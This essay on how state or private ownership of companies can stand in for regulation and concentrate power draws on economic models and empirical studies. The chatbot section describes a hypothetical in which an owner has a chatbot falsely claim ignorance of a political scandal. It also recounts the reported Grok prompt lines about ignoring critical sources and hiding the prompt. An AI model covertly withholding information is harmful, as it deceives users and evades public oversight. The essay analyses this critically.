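# How ownership of companies can take the place of regulation and concentrate political power

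## Directing a company by law and directing it by ownership

Governments can direct a company in two main ways, by passing rules it must obey or by acquiring enough control to tell its managers what to do. *Market in the Theory of Regulation* lists public ownership alongside an extensive regime of public rules. Private owners can also instruct managers, though they cannot pass laws. When a great many people depend on one company for work, housing or information, its owner can settle questions for them that a legislature might otherwise have settled.

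For decades the US government relied mostly on grants, tax incentives and rules. In 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* calls a marked shift in policy. As a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy US Steel, it also took a "golden share" in the steelmaker, a special share with vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the money invested. By June 2026 President Trump was talking about a government stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to Stocklin's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026).

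The claim is that whoever controls a company can order it to do what would otherwise require a law, and faces fewer checks in doing so. This applies to both ministries and billionaires, and both should face the same tests.

### Regulation, ownership and control

Regulation here means public rules, backed by legal penalties, that are imposed from outside on a class of firms or people. Scholars use the word more loosely. Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, found that only 14 percent of 101 of the most-cited articles on the subject, drawn from six disciplines, defined it. Usage was more consistent than this suggests. In nearly all the articles, a public body sets binding standards for private firms, and in more than half it also monitors them and punishes breaches.

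Koop and Lodge also report a test from Christopher Hood and Colin Scott that separates regulating from owning fairly well. A regulator has a mandate to shape another organisation's behaviour but cannot directly interfere in its appointments, spending or decisions, whereas an owner does interfere in them. The test is not generally accepted, though. Of the 101 articles, 98 percent took no position on whether regulator and regulated must be separate, and Hood's later comparative work stopped emphasising that separation.

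Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treat ownership as the purchase of residual control rights, the power to decide whatever law and contract leave open. They start from the fact that nobody can write a contract that covers everything. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies. If the book sells and the publisher wants another run that the contract doesn't provide for, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

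They work out the idea in a model with two dates. At the first date, two firms sign a contract, and each manager then invests effort or money in the relationship. At the second, each firm faces production decisions that were too complicated to describe in advance, and its owner has the right to make them. The parties can still bargain then, and in the model they always reach an efficient deal. Ownership changes how they split the gains. For example, a printer who owns the press can refuse the extra run, so he gets more for agreeing to it. Each manager anticipates this, and one who expects the other side's owner to take much of the gain will invest differently from the start.

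In the model, an owner cannot make an enforceable promise to intervene only when intervention would help, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody managed to list beforehand. This matters for politics because a government that buys a controlling stake and promises to stay passive is making such a promise. This political application extends the theory, which concerns efficiency in business and which Grossman and Hart apply to the insurance industry. Antràs, in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, reviews empirical work suggesting that the theory is relevant to international trade, and also lists key limitations. None of this is evidence of how governments behave once they hold shares.

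Grossman and Hart deliberately make no distinction between ownership and control. In a large company the distinction is unavoidable, because a share can carry two kinds of rights. Control rights are the power to decide what the firm does, through votes, board seats and vetoes. Cash-flow rights are a claim to part of the firm's profits. A passive pension fund may own a small stake in each of several thousand companies and collect dividends from all of them without choosing a director. If it buys non-voting shares, it has cash-flow rights but no vote.

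A founder with super-voting shares is in the opposite position. If she holds 12 percent of the shares, with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, then for every 100 shares in the company she has 120 votes and the other shareholders have 88. She receives 12 percent of the profits but has about 58 percent of the votes. She needs only slightly more than one-eleventh of the shares, about 9 percent, to outvote all the other shareholders together. Votes and powers of appointment are therefore a better guide than dividends to who can give instructions inside a company.

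Even an owner with full control of a company must obey the law, and a lender may be able to block the sale of a machine that secures its loan. Not every use of control concentrates power, in the sense of giving a few people the ability to decide for many with no one able to check or remove them. A factory owner who sets the shifts has power over her workers, but they can quit, sue or organise. Most of what owners do falls far short of extreme power concentration. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. It reserves the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a small group severely disempower a majority of people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* uses a similarly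 high standard, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, and points out that no single institution does so today, not even the most powerful government.

### A chatbot and a scandal

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI are examples. Training produces model weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. An owner who wants a chatbot to answer differently can quickly edit its system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives with each question. The owner can also train the model further, which takes longer and changes the weights themselves. Somebody might one day read an edited prompt, but further training changes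 only numbers, so outsiders have to work out what happened from the model's answers.

Suppose a minister steers a port contract to her brother, newspapers report it, and several million people ask one popular chatbot about it. The government wants the chatbot to stop answering.

If the government uses a statute, its difficulties begin with the drafting. A bill that forbids AI systems to discuss the port contract would draw public attention to the contract. A vaguer bill, such as a ban on automated answers about "unproven allegations against officials", would cover every rival chatbot and probably search engines too, giving all those companies a reason to fight it. Supporters then have to justify the bill in the legislature, where opponents can reply before members vote. If it passes, the government publishes it, an agency has to enforce it, and the companies, and perhaps newspapers or users,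 go to court. In the United States they would invoke the First Amendment, under which courts strike down nearly all laws that suppress speech because of its subject, although how far it protects a chatbot's answers is still in dispute. All this takes months at best. A government with an obedient majority or emergency powers can move much faster, but it still ordinarily leaves a text that people can read and oppose.

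If the same government controls the company, an official can telephone a director whom the government appointed. Shareholders normally delegate control to the board rather than give orders to staff, but this director knows that the government can remove her. She speaks to the chief executive, who speaks to the product team, and an engineer adds one line to the system prompt. That evening the chatbot starts replying that it has no reliable information about the port. Users cannot tell whether it is withholding an answer or really lacks the information. The legislature has not voted on anything, and anyone who might sue has no statute to challenge and probably does not know that a decision was made.

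A government can also make informal requests of a company it does not own, and the company may well comply if it depends on government contracts or licences. But an independent company can refuse and publish the request, if it accepts the risk of doing so. When the government is the controlling owner, it can replace a director who refuses and make the same request of her successor.

Something close to the engineer's part of the story has already happened. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, that the company reverted it once people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point", as Fortune (2025) reported. By his account, the case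 is not evidence of an owner giving orders, but it does show that one employee could make such a change without anyone's approval.

It also shows how much depended on the prompt being visible. The Independent noted that users could read Grok's instructions, unlike those of some more closed companies. Yet The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin called this a precaution against the prompt appearing in answers by accident. A legislature usually has to publish its laws, whereas xAI's openness was a company practice that it could end.

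Openness did not settle arguments about later changes either. In July 2025, users accused Grok of a rightward tilt after xAI told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* raises concerns about meddling, but also notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. Owners evidently have limited control over a model's opinions. Making a model refuse one topic is probably easier than giving it a worldview, and the government in the example only needs the model to refuse.

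A private owner might want the same silence, perhaps because the founder with 58 percent of the votes is a friend of the minister or because her own firm won the port contract. The steps are the same, except that no official has to call, and she has less to fear from a court. The First Amendment restrains the US government and leaves private companies free to choose what they publish, so a user has no free-speech claim against her, and she may be able to claim free-speech protection for her own choice of topics. A state owner risks having judges treat the company as part of the government and hold it to constitutional limits.

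| | A law | A state owner's instruction | A private owner's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Every firm in the class | One firm | One firm |
| Publicity | Published text, open debate | None, unless someone leaks it or the prompt is open | None, unless someone leaks it or the prompt is open |
| Speed | Usually months | Hours | Hours |
| Reasons given | Argued in the legislature | None owed to the public | None owed to the public |
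| Review by a court | Affected parties can attack the law itself | Uncertain; depends on whether the firm counts as the state | Mostly limited to suits by shareholders |

Directing a company by ownership does not entirely avoid court review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* describes a lawsuit in which Intel's shareholders argue, against both the company's board and the US government, that the government had no right to demand shares in exchange for grants. But that suit is about how the government got its stake. A shareholder who wanted to contest a line in a system prompt would first have to find out about it and then argue that it harmed the company, which is a different complaint from a citizen's.

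For anyone who wants the scandal to go away, a law has the advantage of applying to every company. An owner's instruction affects only one company's product, and people can take their questions to a rival. How well ownership can stand in for law therefore depends heavily on how many people rely on that company and how easily they can leave it. Instructing one company achieves little if there are twenty popular chatbots under separate owners, but a lot if there are only two.

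### Three claims that people run together

People who worry about ownership as a form of government tend to slide between three claims, and they need different evidence.

Ownership can take the place of a rule. A legislature could require chatbots to check their users' ages, but a government that controls the leading chatbot company can simply have it do so. A valid law could have produced the same result, so the objection is that the government acted without a debate, a published text, or a rule that applies to every company. A fair reply is that the legislative procedure is slow and that, in a particular case, ownership achieves the result with less burden on society.

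Another claim is that ownership weakens the rules that remain. The economist Roger Noll, in work that Koop and Lodge summarise, describes a regulator as a referee between other parties, with no direct budgetary stake of its own in the outcome. A treasury that owns a tenth of a company does have a stake. If a new safety rule would lower the company's value by $1 billion, the treasury's holding would lose $100 million, and the treasury may complain to the officials who write the rule. A private owner would have to use the company's money or reach to persuade officials to be lenient. This claim is about how officials behave, so an engineer's ability to change a system prompt in an evening is not evidence for it.

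The most serious claim is that ownership gives power over matters no rule could lawfully reach. The port scandal is an example in any country whose constitution protects discussion of it. Courts there would strike down a statute suppressing that discussion, but an instruction to the company to suppress it might never come before them. In a country without such protection, the same instruction only replaces a law that the government could have passed. So whether a case supports the claim depends on the legal system around the firm as well as on what the owner did. The founder's case is odder, since a private citizen has no power to make rules for the public. She can still keep the port contract out of most people's conversations if enough of them get their news from her chatbot.

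## When owning a company works better than regulating it

A regulator can enforce only written standards, and much of what a government wants from a company is hard to write down. A regulator can require a prison to serve three meals a day, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may hit a prisoner. A government that owns the prison doesn't need that list, because it can tell the manager to stop when something looks wrong. The best argument for state ownership starts from this advantage, and it applies even when nobody in government wants to hide a scandal.

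### When ownership makes no difference

David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz (1987), in *Privatization, Information and Incentives*, asked when a government could get from a private company exactly what it would get from one it owned. Their answer involves an auction. Suppose a city promises to pay whoever runs its waterworks the full value of the water to the public, and then sells the right to run them to the highest bidder. The winner will make an improvement worth $10 million to residents if it costs her $6 million, because she gains $4 million, but not if it costs her $12 million. A perfectly public-spirited manager would make the same choices. The winner doesn't get rich at the city's expense, because rival bidders who expected the same profit have already pushed up the winning bid by about that amount.

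The result holds only if there are several bidders who know equally little about future costs and don't mind risk, and if the government can measure what the service is worth and will keep its promise to pay. Few real services come close to meeting these conditions, but the theorem does rule out the common argument that greed alone makes private ownership worse, since the winner of this auction is as greedy as any other private owner.

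If a contract could cover every eventuality, public and private ownership could always produce the same results, so any real difference between them must come from what the contract leaves out. Sappington and Stiglitz thought the main difference was how easily a government can intervene once production is under way. A government can give orders to its own manager, but it has to renegotiate with a private firm. Easy intervention also has a drawback, because a manager who expects the government to take whatever he gains will put less into the business.

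### What a private contractor leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model this difference in *The Proper Scope of Government*, using Grossman and Hart's idea of residual control rights. They study whether a government should run a service itself or hire a contractor. They also note that any regulatory policy amounts to an incomplete contract, so their reasoning also applies to the choice between owning a company and regulating it.

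In the model, one manager runs a facility such as a prison. He can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). He can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after subtracting the added costs. The contract is too vague to forbid either change, and no court could measure the effects. Whoever owns the facility decides whether to allow the changes.

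A private owner-manager can cut costs without asking permission. He keeps the savings, and the government bears the loss of quality. To earn anything from an improvement, he has to negotiate a new price with the government, and they split the value of the improvement equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and the government can replace him and still carry out part of his idea. He and the government therefore bargain only over λ, the fraction of the gain that depends on him personally, and he gets half of it.

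| Whose aim | What that person or group tries to make as large as possible |
|---|---|
| Society | c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i |
| Private owner-manager | c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i |
| Public manager | (λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i |

The private manager's line has no b(e) in it. He isn't malicious, but the lost quality costs him nothing.

In an invented example, λ is one half, so the public manager receives a quarter of any net gain. A cost cut would save $100, do $80 of damage and take $50 worth of effort. The $20 net gain to society doesn't justify the effort, but the private manager makes the cut because he gets the full $100 of savings. Under state ownership, the manager would get only $5, so he doesn't make it. An improvement worth $100 that takes $40 worth of effort would benefit society. The private manager makes it because his share is $50, but the public manager doesn't because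 he would receive only $25.

Hart and colleagues prove in a general model that private owners put too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality, while public managers put too little into both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. State ownership is better when the damage from cost cuts is nearly as large as the savings, and when either quality improvements matter little or public managers have about as strong an incentive to make them as private owners do.

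Competition can overturn this. If customers can judge quality for themselves and switch freely among many suppliers, a private owner who lets quality slip gets a lower price, so he takes b(e) into account again. The case for ownership is therefore strongest where customers can't leave, as in a prison, or can't tell what they are getting, like the people in the port scandal who didn't know what their chatbot was withholding.

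### Prisons, hospitals and nuclear weapons

Private prisons in the United States grew from about 1,200 places in 1985 to almost 50,000 at the end of 1994. Hart and colleagues estimate that private prisons cost perhaps 10 percent less per prisoner than public ones. Labour made up two-thirds of the cost, and public guards earned roughly 15 percent more than private guards, so the difference in wages accounts for about all of the saving.

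The contracts contained substantial requirements. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions. They were quite specific about food but much vaguer about force, which guards could use only as a last resort, in "justifiable" self-defence, to protect others or property, or to prevent escapes. A contractor could save money by hiring cheaper guards and training them less without clearly breaking such a rule.

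The evidence that contractors did so is thin. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6 at the state prisons. But the state rated all three prisons highly and warned that they might report incidents differently. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico favoured the private one. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor had underbid a rival partly by assuming lower wages, and it hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

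Gaps in the contract caused only part of that failure. The contractor broke explicit training requirements, and the immigration service didn't do what it could to enforce them. A government that can't enforce a contract may not run a detention centre well either. Hart and colleagues conclude only that the theoretical case against private prisons is plausible, and strongest for maximum-security ones.

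"The Proper Scope of Government" favours private rubbish collection because cutting costs there does little harm. It treats hospitals as a much harder case, because innovation is very valuable, careless cost-cutting is very damaging, and patients often can't tell whether they have received good care. A frontier AI company seems closer to a hospital than to a prison in this respect. It could shorten its safety testing in ways that users wouldn't notice, but a state-run laboratory might fail to develop better tests.

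The most convincing case for government ownership concerns armed force. Hart and colleagues imagine a government that sells its nuclear weapons to a company and signs a contract about their use. In an emergency, the company could find a gap in the contract and withhold the weapons until the government paid, or it could threaten the country with them. A general could also attempt blackmail, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion alone, whereas with a company it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late.

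The case for letting private firms design weapons is that a government can specify how a missile should perform and that innovation matters a great deal. This works because the firm hands over the missile. But a company that trains an AI model with military uses keeps a copy of the weights unless someone makes it give them up, so it both designs the model and holds it. This is a better argument for government ownership of AI companies than the usual complaints about profit.

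But a minister who can dismiss a director on suspicion, without proving a breach, can also dismiss one who won't silence a chatbot. This problem doesn't arise in the main model, which assumes that the government perfectly represents society. Hart and colleagues later relax that assumption in two cases. In one, a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a contractor will pay a bribe for a profitable contract, while a warden without job security has little reason to pay one. In the other, a politician who wins votes by handing out public jobs privatises too little. Neither case covers a government that stays in office by using what a company produces, such as a chatbot's answers.

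### Adding up private harm and state harm

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, take the state's misconduct into account from the start. They rank four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives officials, from least to most. Their example is the sale of company shares, where buyers need the truth about the company. A society can rely on market discipline, where sellers tell the truth because they want buyers to trust them next time. It can let cheated buyers sue. It can set up an agency that decides what companies must disclose, inspects their books and punishes them. Or the state can take over the sale of shares itself.

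They expect private parties to do less harm, and the state to do more, further along this series. Private harm, which they call "disorder", includes theft, fraud, monopoly pricing, and bribing or threatening judges. State harm, or "dictatorship", includes seizing property and using rules to keep out a favoured firm's competitors. A regulator can prevent things that a court could only compensate for later, but it can also harass honest firms. The best choice is the one with the smallest total harm.

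Djankov and colleagues draw this as a curve and don't put figures on it. The figures below are invented.

| | Market discipline | Private lawsuits | Regulation | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private harm | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| State harm | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | **7** | 9 |
| Total if private harm triples | 28 | 20 | 13 | **11** |
| Total if private harm triples and state harm doubles | 29 | 22 | **17** | 19 |

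At first, regulation has the lowest total harm, at 7. If a new technology triples the private harm under every arrangement, ownership has the lowest total, at 11. If the technology also doubles the harm the state can do to people, regulation again has the lowest total, at 17.

The reason is that the last step of the series, from regulation to ownership, removes 2 units of private harm and adds 4 units of state harm. If the technology triples private harm, the step removes 6 units and adds 4, so ownership is better than regulation. If it also doubles state harm, the step removes 6 units and adds 8, so ownership is worse. With these figures, ownership is best only if the technology multiplies private harm by more than twice as much as it multiplies state harm. Different figures would give a different threshold, but there would still be one.

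So the case for nationalising a company has to show more than that its technology has become too dangerous for private hands. An AI model that could help a small group attack a power grid might also help the government that owns it to read everyone's messages. Supporters and opponents of nationalisation both have to estimate both dangers. Even the best arrangement is less safe than it was before, and in the table the lowest available total rises from 7 to 17.

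New technology changed which form of control worked best in the United States, though the result was regulation rather than ownership. Before 1900, Americans mostly settled commercial disputes through private lawsuits. Djankov and colleagues, drawing on work by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, argue that railroads and other large firms then made lawsuits inadequate. The firms injured passengers and workers, and they could hire better lawyers than the people who sued them, or bribe the judge. Between 1887 and 1917, reformers gave agencies control over railroad prices, food safety, workplaces and much else. By their account, the reforms were worthwhile even though total harm may still have been higher than in the mid-nineteenth century.

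Djankov and colleagues reserve state ownership for monopolies that neither competition nor regulation can control, services whose quality only full state control can ensure, and threats to public safety. They cite the poor record of state enterprises as its drawback. They also accept that governments often choose institutions to stay in power and get rich, so officials weighing ownership against regulation may not count the harm their own self-interest could cause.

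One weakness of the sum is that it treats units of private harm and state harm as interchangeable. If a company poisons a river, a later government can punish it and perhaps repair the damage. But a ruler who uses a company to make himself impossible to remove, or a private owner who becomes powerful enough to control courts and officials, also removes the people who might have corrected other mistakes. It's hard to know how many units of harm to assign to that loss.

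Some measures don't fit in the series because they make both kinds of harm worse. In the journal version of their paper, Djankov and colleagues give the example of price controls, where officials set prices to suit their friends while customers queue and pay bribes. State ownership would also fall outside the series if a company treated the public worse once the government owned it.

### Whether governments police what they own

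*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared publicly and privately owned facilities that had to obey the same two US laws. For the Clean Air Act, it covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. About 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals were publicly owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covered 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. About 89 percent of these were publicly owned. The comparison adjusted for facility size, earlier violations, state, year, and the county's income and ethnic make-up.

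Public facilities broke the rules more often than private ones, according to figures on the London School of Economics blog. Public power plants and hospitals were 20 percent more likely to commit high-priority violations of the Clean Air Act, which are serious and often persistent. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations, such as exceeding the limit for a contaminant, and were 29 percent more likely to break the rules on testing and reporting.

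These percentages make small differences look large. Only about 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. For water utilities, it added 0.02 health violations a year, where the average was 0.15. The gap in testing and reporting was bigger, at 0.18 extra violations on an average of 0.69. It is probably better evidence about management, because a utility's staff decide whether to take samples but may have no control over how dirty the river already is.

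The evidence that regulators punish public owners less is weaker and depends mostly on fines. Regulators were 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had violated the Clean Air Act than a private one, but only 1 percent less likely to impose any punitive sanction. For water utilities, the gap in formal enforcement was 3 percent.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can often pass on the cost of a new filter to its customers, but the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise rates. When a regulator fines a city's waterworks, the people the fine is supposed to protect end up paying it, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the waterworks. Public agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to build a dam despite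 environmental laws, then obtained an exemption from Congress. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, in a 1977 essay that Konisky and Teodoro discuss, concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

This evidence is limited because nobody assigned the facilities to public or private owners at random, and governments may end up running the ones that private firms don't want. A 2008 analysis of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro say that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs. Most of the public owners were also cities and other local bodies, while the regulators were state and federal agencies with no stake in the facilities they inspected. A national government that both owned and regulated an AI company would have more reason to be lenient,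 but this study can't measure how much more.

Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, come closer to that situation in their study of publicly traded European utilities between 1994 and 2005. Where an independent agency regulated the company, state ownership tended to go with a higher market value relative to accounting value, mainly in countries with weak checks on the executive. They suggest the likely reason is that politicians there pressure the agency to help the state's firms. The evidence is indirect, because share prices can be high for other reasons, but it fits the worry that a treasury with a stake in a company will complain about rules that lower the company's value.

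Politicians can also influence privately owned businesses. Boylan's *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?* starts from the common belief that politics distorts the decisions of both regulated private firms and government enterprises. A fair comparison would count the failures of private firms as well as those of state firms.

### Cheap loans where the party was strong

When a company breaks pollution rules, the government has failed to control it. *The effects of government ownership on bank lending* (Sapienza, 2004) examines what happens when politicians do control a company. In 1995 state-owned banks held 58 percent of Italian bank assets. Until 1993 a committee appointed the heads of these banks, and Sapienza says the parties had seats on it according to their strength in Parliament. In 1992 the committee filled 131 senior posts in three meetings.

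A state bank's low profits wouldn't show whether politicians were misusing it, because it might be helping poor regions or its managers might be lazy. Sapienza therefore compared individual loans. Her sample covered 85 banks from 1991 to 1995, of which 43 were state-owned, 40 were private and two changed from state to private ownership. She looked at ordinary credit lines and, where she could, compared the interest rates the same firm paid a state bank and a private bank in the same year. Otherwise she matched the firm with one of similar size that had the same risk score and was in the same industry and part of the country. Both kinds of bank could see that score, so they had the same basic information about the borrower.

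State banks charged about 0.44 percentage points less interest than private banks, or about $4,400 a year on a $1 million loan. Firms got the discount even when they could borrow from private banks, so it is hard to defend as help for firms that nobody else would lend to. Large firms and firms in the poorer south benefited most.

Sapienza admits that some of this has innocent explanations, since a well-meaning government might want cheap credit in a poor region and weak managers might favour large customers. So she collected the party affiliations of the chairmen of 36 state banks from newspapers and combined them with local election results. The stronger a chairman's party was in the area where the bank was lending, the lower the interest rate. This held when she compared each bank and each firm with itself, which rules out the explanation that some banks always charged less or some firms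 were always safer borrowers.

Sapienza's study is good evidence that party politics affected lending by Italian state banks. It doesn't show that the loans won votes, since a party might have been rewarding old supporters or favouring people its officials already knew. It also doesn't show that owners of other kinds of company behave the same way, because a bank has unusually many favours to hand out. But state ownership let the parties subsidise firms in their strongholds without passing a law. An open subsidy would have required Parliament to approve the money and say who qualified. A state bank could subsidise firms one loan at a time, in contracts so confidential that Sapienza needed data collected for bank supervisors to find the pattern.

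## How a state controls a company with few or no shares

Italian parties used state-owned banks to steer cheap loans to their strongholds. Politicians also get favours from companies in which the state has no shares, by offering subsidies, attaching conditions to permits or threatening trouble. If these methods always worked as well as ownership, governments would not need to buy shares to gain influence.

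### Surplus jobs and who pays for them

In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) asked why ownership should matter when a politician can bargain with any firm. In their model, the politician wants a firm to hire more workers than it needs, because the workers or their union will support him. The manager acts for the private shareholders and wants profit. The politician can offer the firm a Treasury subsidy, and he and the manager can bribe each other.

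The politician tries to maximize B(L) − C(T) + b. B(L) is what the surplus jobs are worth to him. T is what the Treasury loses, including the subsidy and its share of any lost profit, and C(T) is the political trouble this causes him. The bribe he receives is b, which is negative if he pays the manager. C(T) is generally smaller than T because he is spending the public's money.

The manager tries to maximize απ + T − wL − b, where π is the profit before any surplus hiring, α is the fraction of the firm that is privately owned and w is the wage.

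Suppose there are no subsidies, and some surplus jobs are worth 6 to the politician but would cost a privately owned firm 10. If the politician controls hiring, the manager can pay him 8 not to create the jobs. That leaves the politician 2 better off than the jobs would have, and it saves the firm 2. If the manager controls hiring, the politician would pay at most 6 for jobs that cost 10, so they can't make a deal. The firm doesn't create the jobs in either case, and control determines only whether the manager has to pay the 8.

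This is a version of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain and pay each other freely will reach the same efficient outcome no matter who starts with the rights. The outcome is efficient only for the two people bargaining. If the model includes subsidies again, they would also take money from the Treasury and divide it between them, until taking another dollar caused the politician a dollar's worth of trouble.

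Side payments are risky in practice because bribery is illegal almost everywhere and no court will enforce the bargain. A politician who has taken 8 to give up the jobs can still demand them later. Without bribes, whether the jobs are created depends on who controls hiring. A politician creates them because he gains 6 while the firm bears the cost of 10, but a manager doesn't.

A politician who doesn't control a firm may still be able to buy the jobs with public money. If the jobs are worth 6 to him and cost the firm 10, a subsidy of 11 that causes him only 4 worth of political trouble leaves him 2 ahead and the firm 1 ahead. Shleifer and Vishny expect this to be harder when the firm is profitable, because a subsidy to rich shareholders could cause a scandal. Private control therefore protects a firm better when it makes money and someone monitors the Treasury's spending.

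Their model also gives a reason to worry about small state shareholdings. The surplus jobs cost the Treasury 10 if the state owns the whole firm, but only 1 if it owns a tenth, because private shareholders bear the other 9. A politician who controls a firm therefore prefers other people to own its profits, and if there are no bribes, he demands more surplus jobs as the private share rises. In the extreme case, a golden share with no claim on profits, officials make the decision and the shareholders bear the whole cost.

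Shleifer and Vishny mention that L can also stand for things other than jobs, such as cheap food for city dwellers or lower pollution, so a politician might use control to make a company do something good. They admit that they assume what politicians want, without modelling elections or parties.

Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, tested a simplified version of the model on World Bank surveys of firms in 105 countries from 2006 to 2010. In their version, the politician always has control and takes as large a bribe as the manager can bear. It predicts that firms with more state ownership will pay less in bribes, because the state's share of the profit leaves the manager less to hand over. It also predicts that state ownership won't affect the obstacles politicians put in a firm's way.

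Among 15,428 firms, each additional percentage point of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in bribes a year. The average firm reported paying $2,746. But managers of firms with more state ownership were also less likely to call corruption a serious obstacle, which contradicts the model.

The bribery result is fragile too. The evidence was strong only in Europe and Central Asia, where the figure was about $50, and the relationship disappeared when Billon and Gillanders measured bribes as a share of sales. Only 1.6 percent of the firms they surveyed had any state ownership. Because they assume that the politician always has control, they can't test the most important claim here, that control decides the outcome when the two sides can't pay each other.

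### From a majority stake to a threat

Governments have many options between owning a company outright and leaving it alone. These are the main ones.

| Form of control | What the state can order or block | What the firm can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Majority stake | It can elect the board, and through the board order any lawful policy | Very little, though directors may owe duties to the other shareholders |
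| Golden share | It can block the decisions that the share's terms list, and sometimes appoint a director | Any request that the terms don't cover |
| Board seat | It can see plans early, argue and cast one vote | Any proposal that the other directors vote down |
| Warrant (a right to buy shares later at a set price) | Nothing until it buys the shares, though the terms can make some decisions expensive | Everything, if the firm accepts the expense |
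| Revenue share | Usually nothing beyond collecting its money | Everything except payment |
| Dependence on government contracts | It can set terms for what it buys, or buy elsewhere | Any term, if the firm can survive without the contract |
| Licence | It can block an activity until the firm meets its conditions | Unlawful conditions, if the firm can afford to wait for a court |
| Threat | Nothing formally, but potentially anything | Everything, if the firm can bear the harm or prove the threat in court |

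Of these, only a majority stake gives the state a general right to order a company to do something new. A veto can have a similar effect, since blocking the closure of a plant amounts to ordering the company to keep it open. But a government with only a veto can't make the plant produce something else.

A company can more freely refuse the government's demands when it needs little else from the government. In July 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sought 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a battery startup, according to a Reuters report discussed in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9 percent, but Commerce insisted on 51. Lutnick proposed putting $1 billion that Japan had pledged to invest in the United States into a factory. The two governments would have controlled the factory, and Pure Lithium would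 have run it for a share of the revenue. The company was already talking to other possible partners, and it turned him down.

The rare earths producer MP Materials would find it much harder to do that. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become its largest shareholder, lend it money, guarantee a minimum price for its main product for ten years and make sure that its new factory could sell all its magnets. An official who wanted a favour from the company could use the loan, the price guarantee or the magnet sales as leverage, without relying on the shares.

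### One percent in China

China has gone far in separating control from ownership. In 2013 the Communist Party proposed "special management shares" for state media firms it was restructuring, and the state later began using them in private internet companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes stakes, often of just 1 percent, that carry vetoes over matters such as investment and executive appointments. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates and censors the Chinese internet, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, and appointed one of its three directors.

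Cheng and Lim studied 15 companies that the government had named national champions in AI. The state held an average stake of 6.17 percent and had no stake in ten of the companies. They conclude that the state usually guides these firms as a minority investor and leaves daily management to the founders. But their figures cover only parent companies, so Tencent appears with a state stake of zero even though the Cyberspace Administration's fund holds shares in one of its subsidiaries.

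Cheng and Lim give two examples of how a minority stake works. A subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Mobile held about 12 percent of iFlytek, which makes voice-recognition software. The subsidiary had promised not to buy more without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders, but it got a seat on the board and the right to nominate a member of the committee that advises on long-term plans and research. At the insurer Ping An, an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen has 5.29 percent, and the investment company's Communist Party secretary sits on a similar committee. Ping An reported in 2024 that it had adopted all of the committee members' suggestions. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign of influence, but boards often accept what their committees recommend, and Ping An's report doesn't show which suggestions came from the party secretary.

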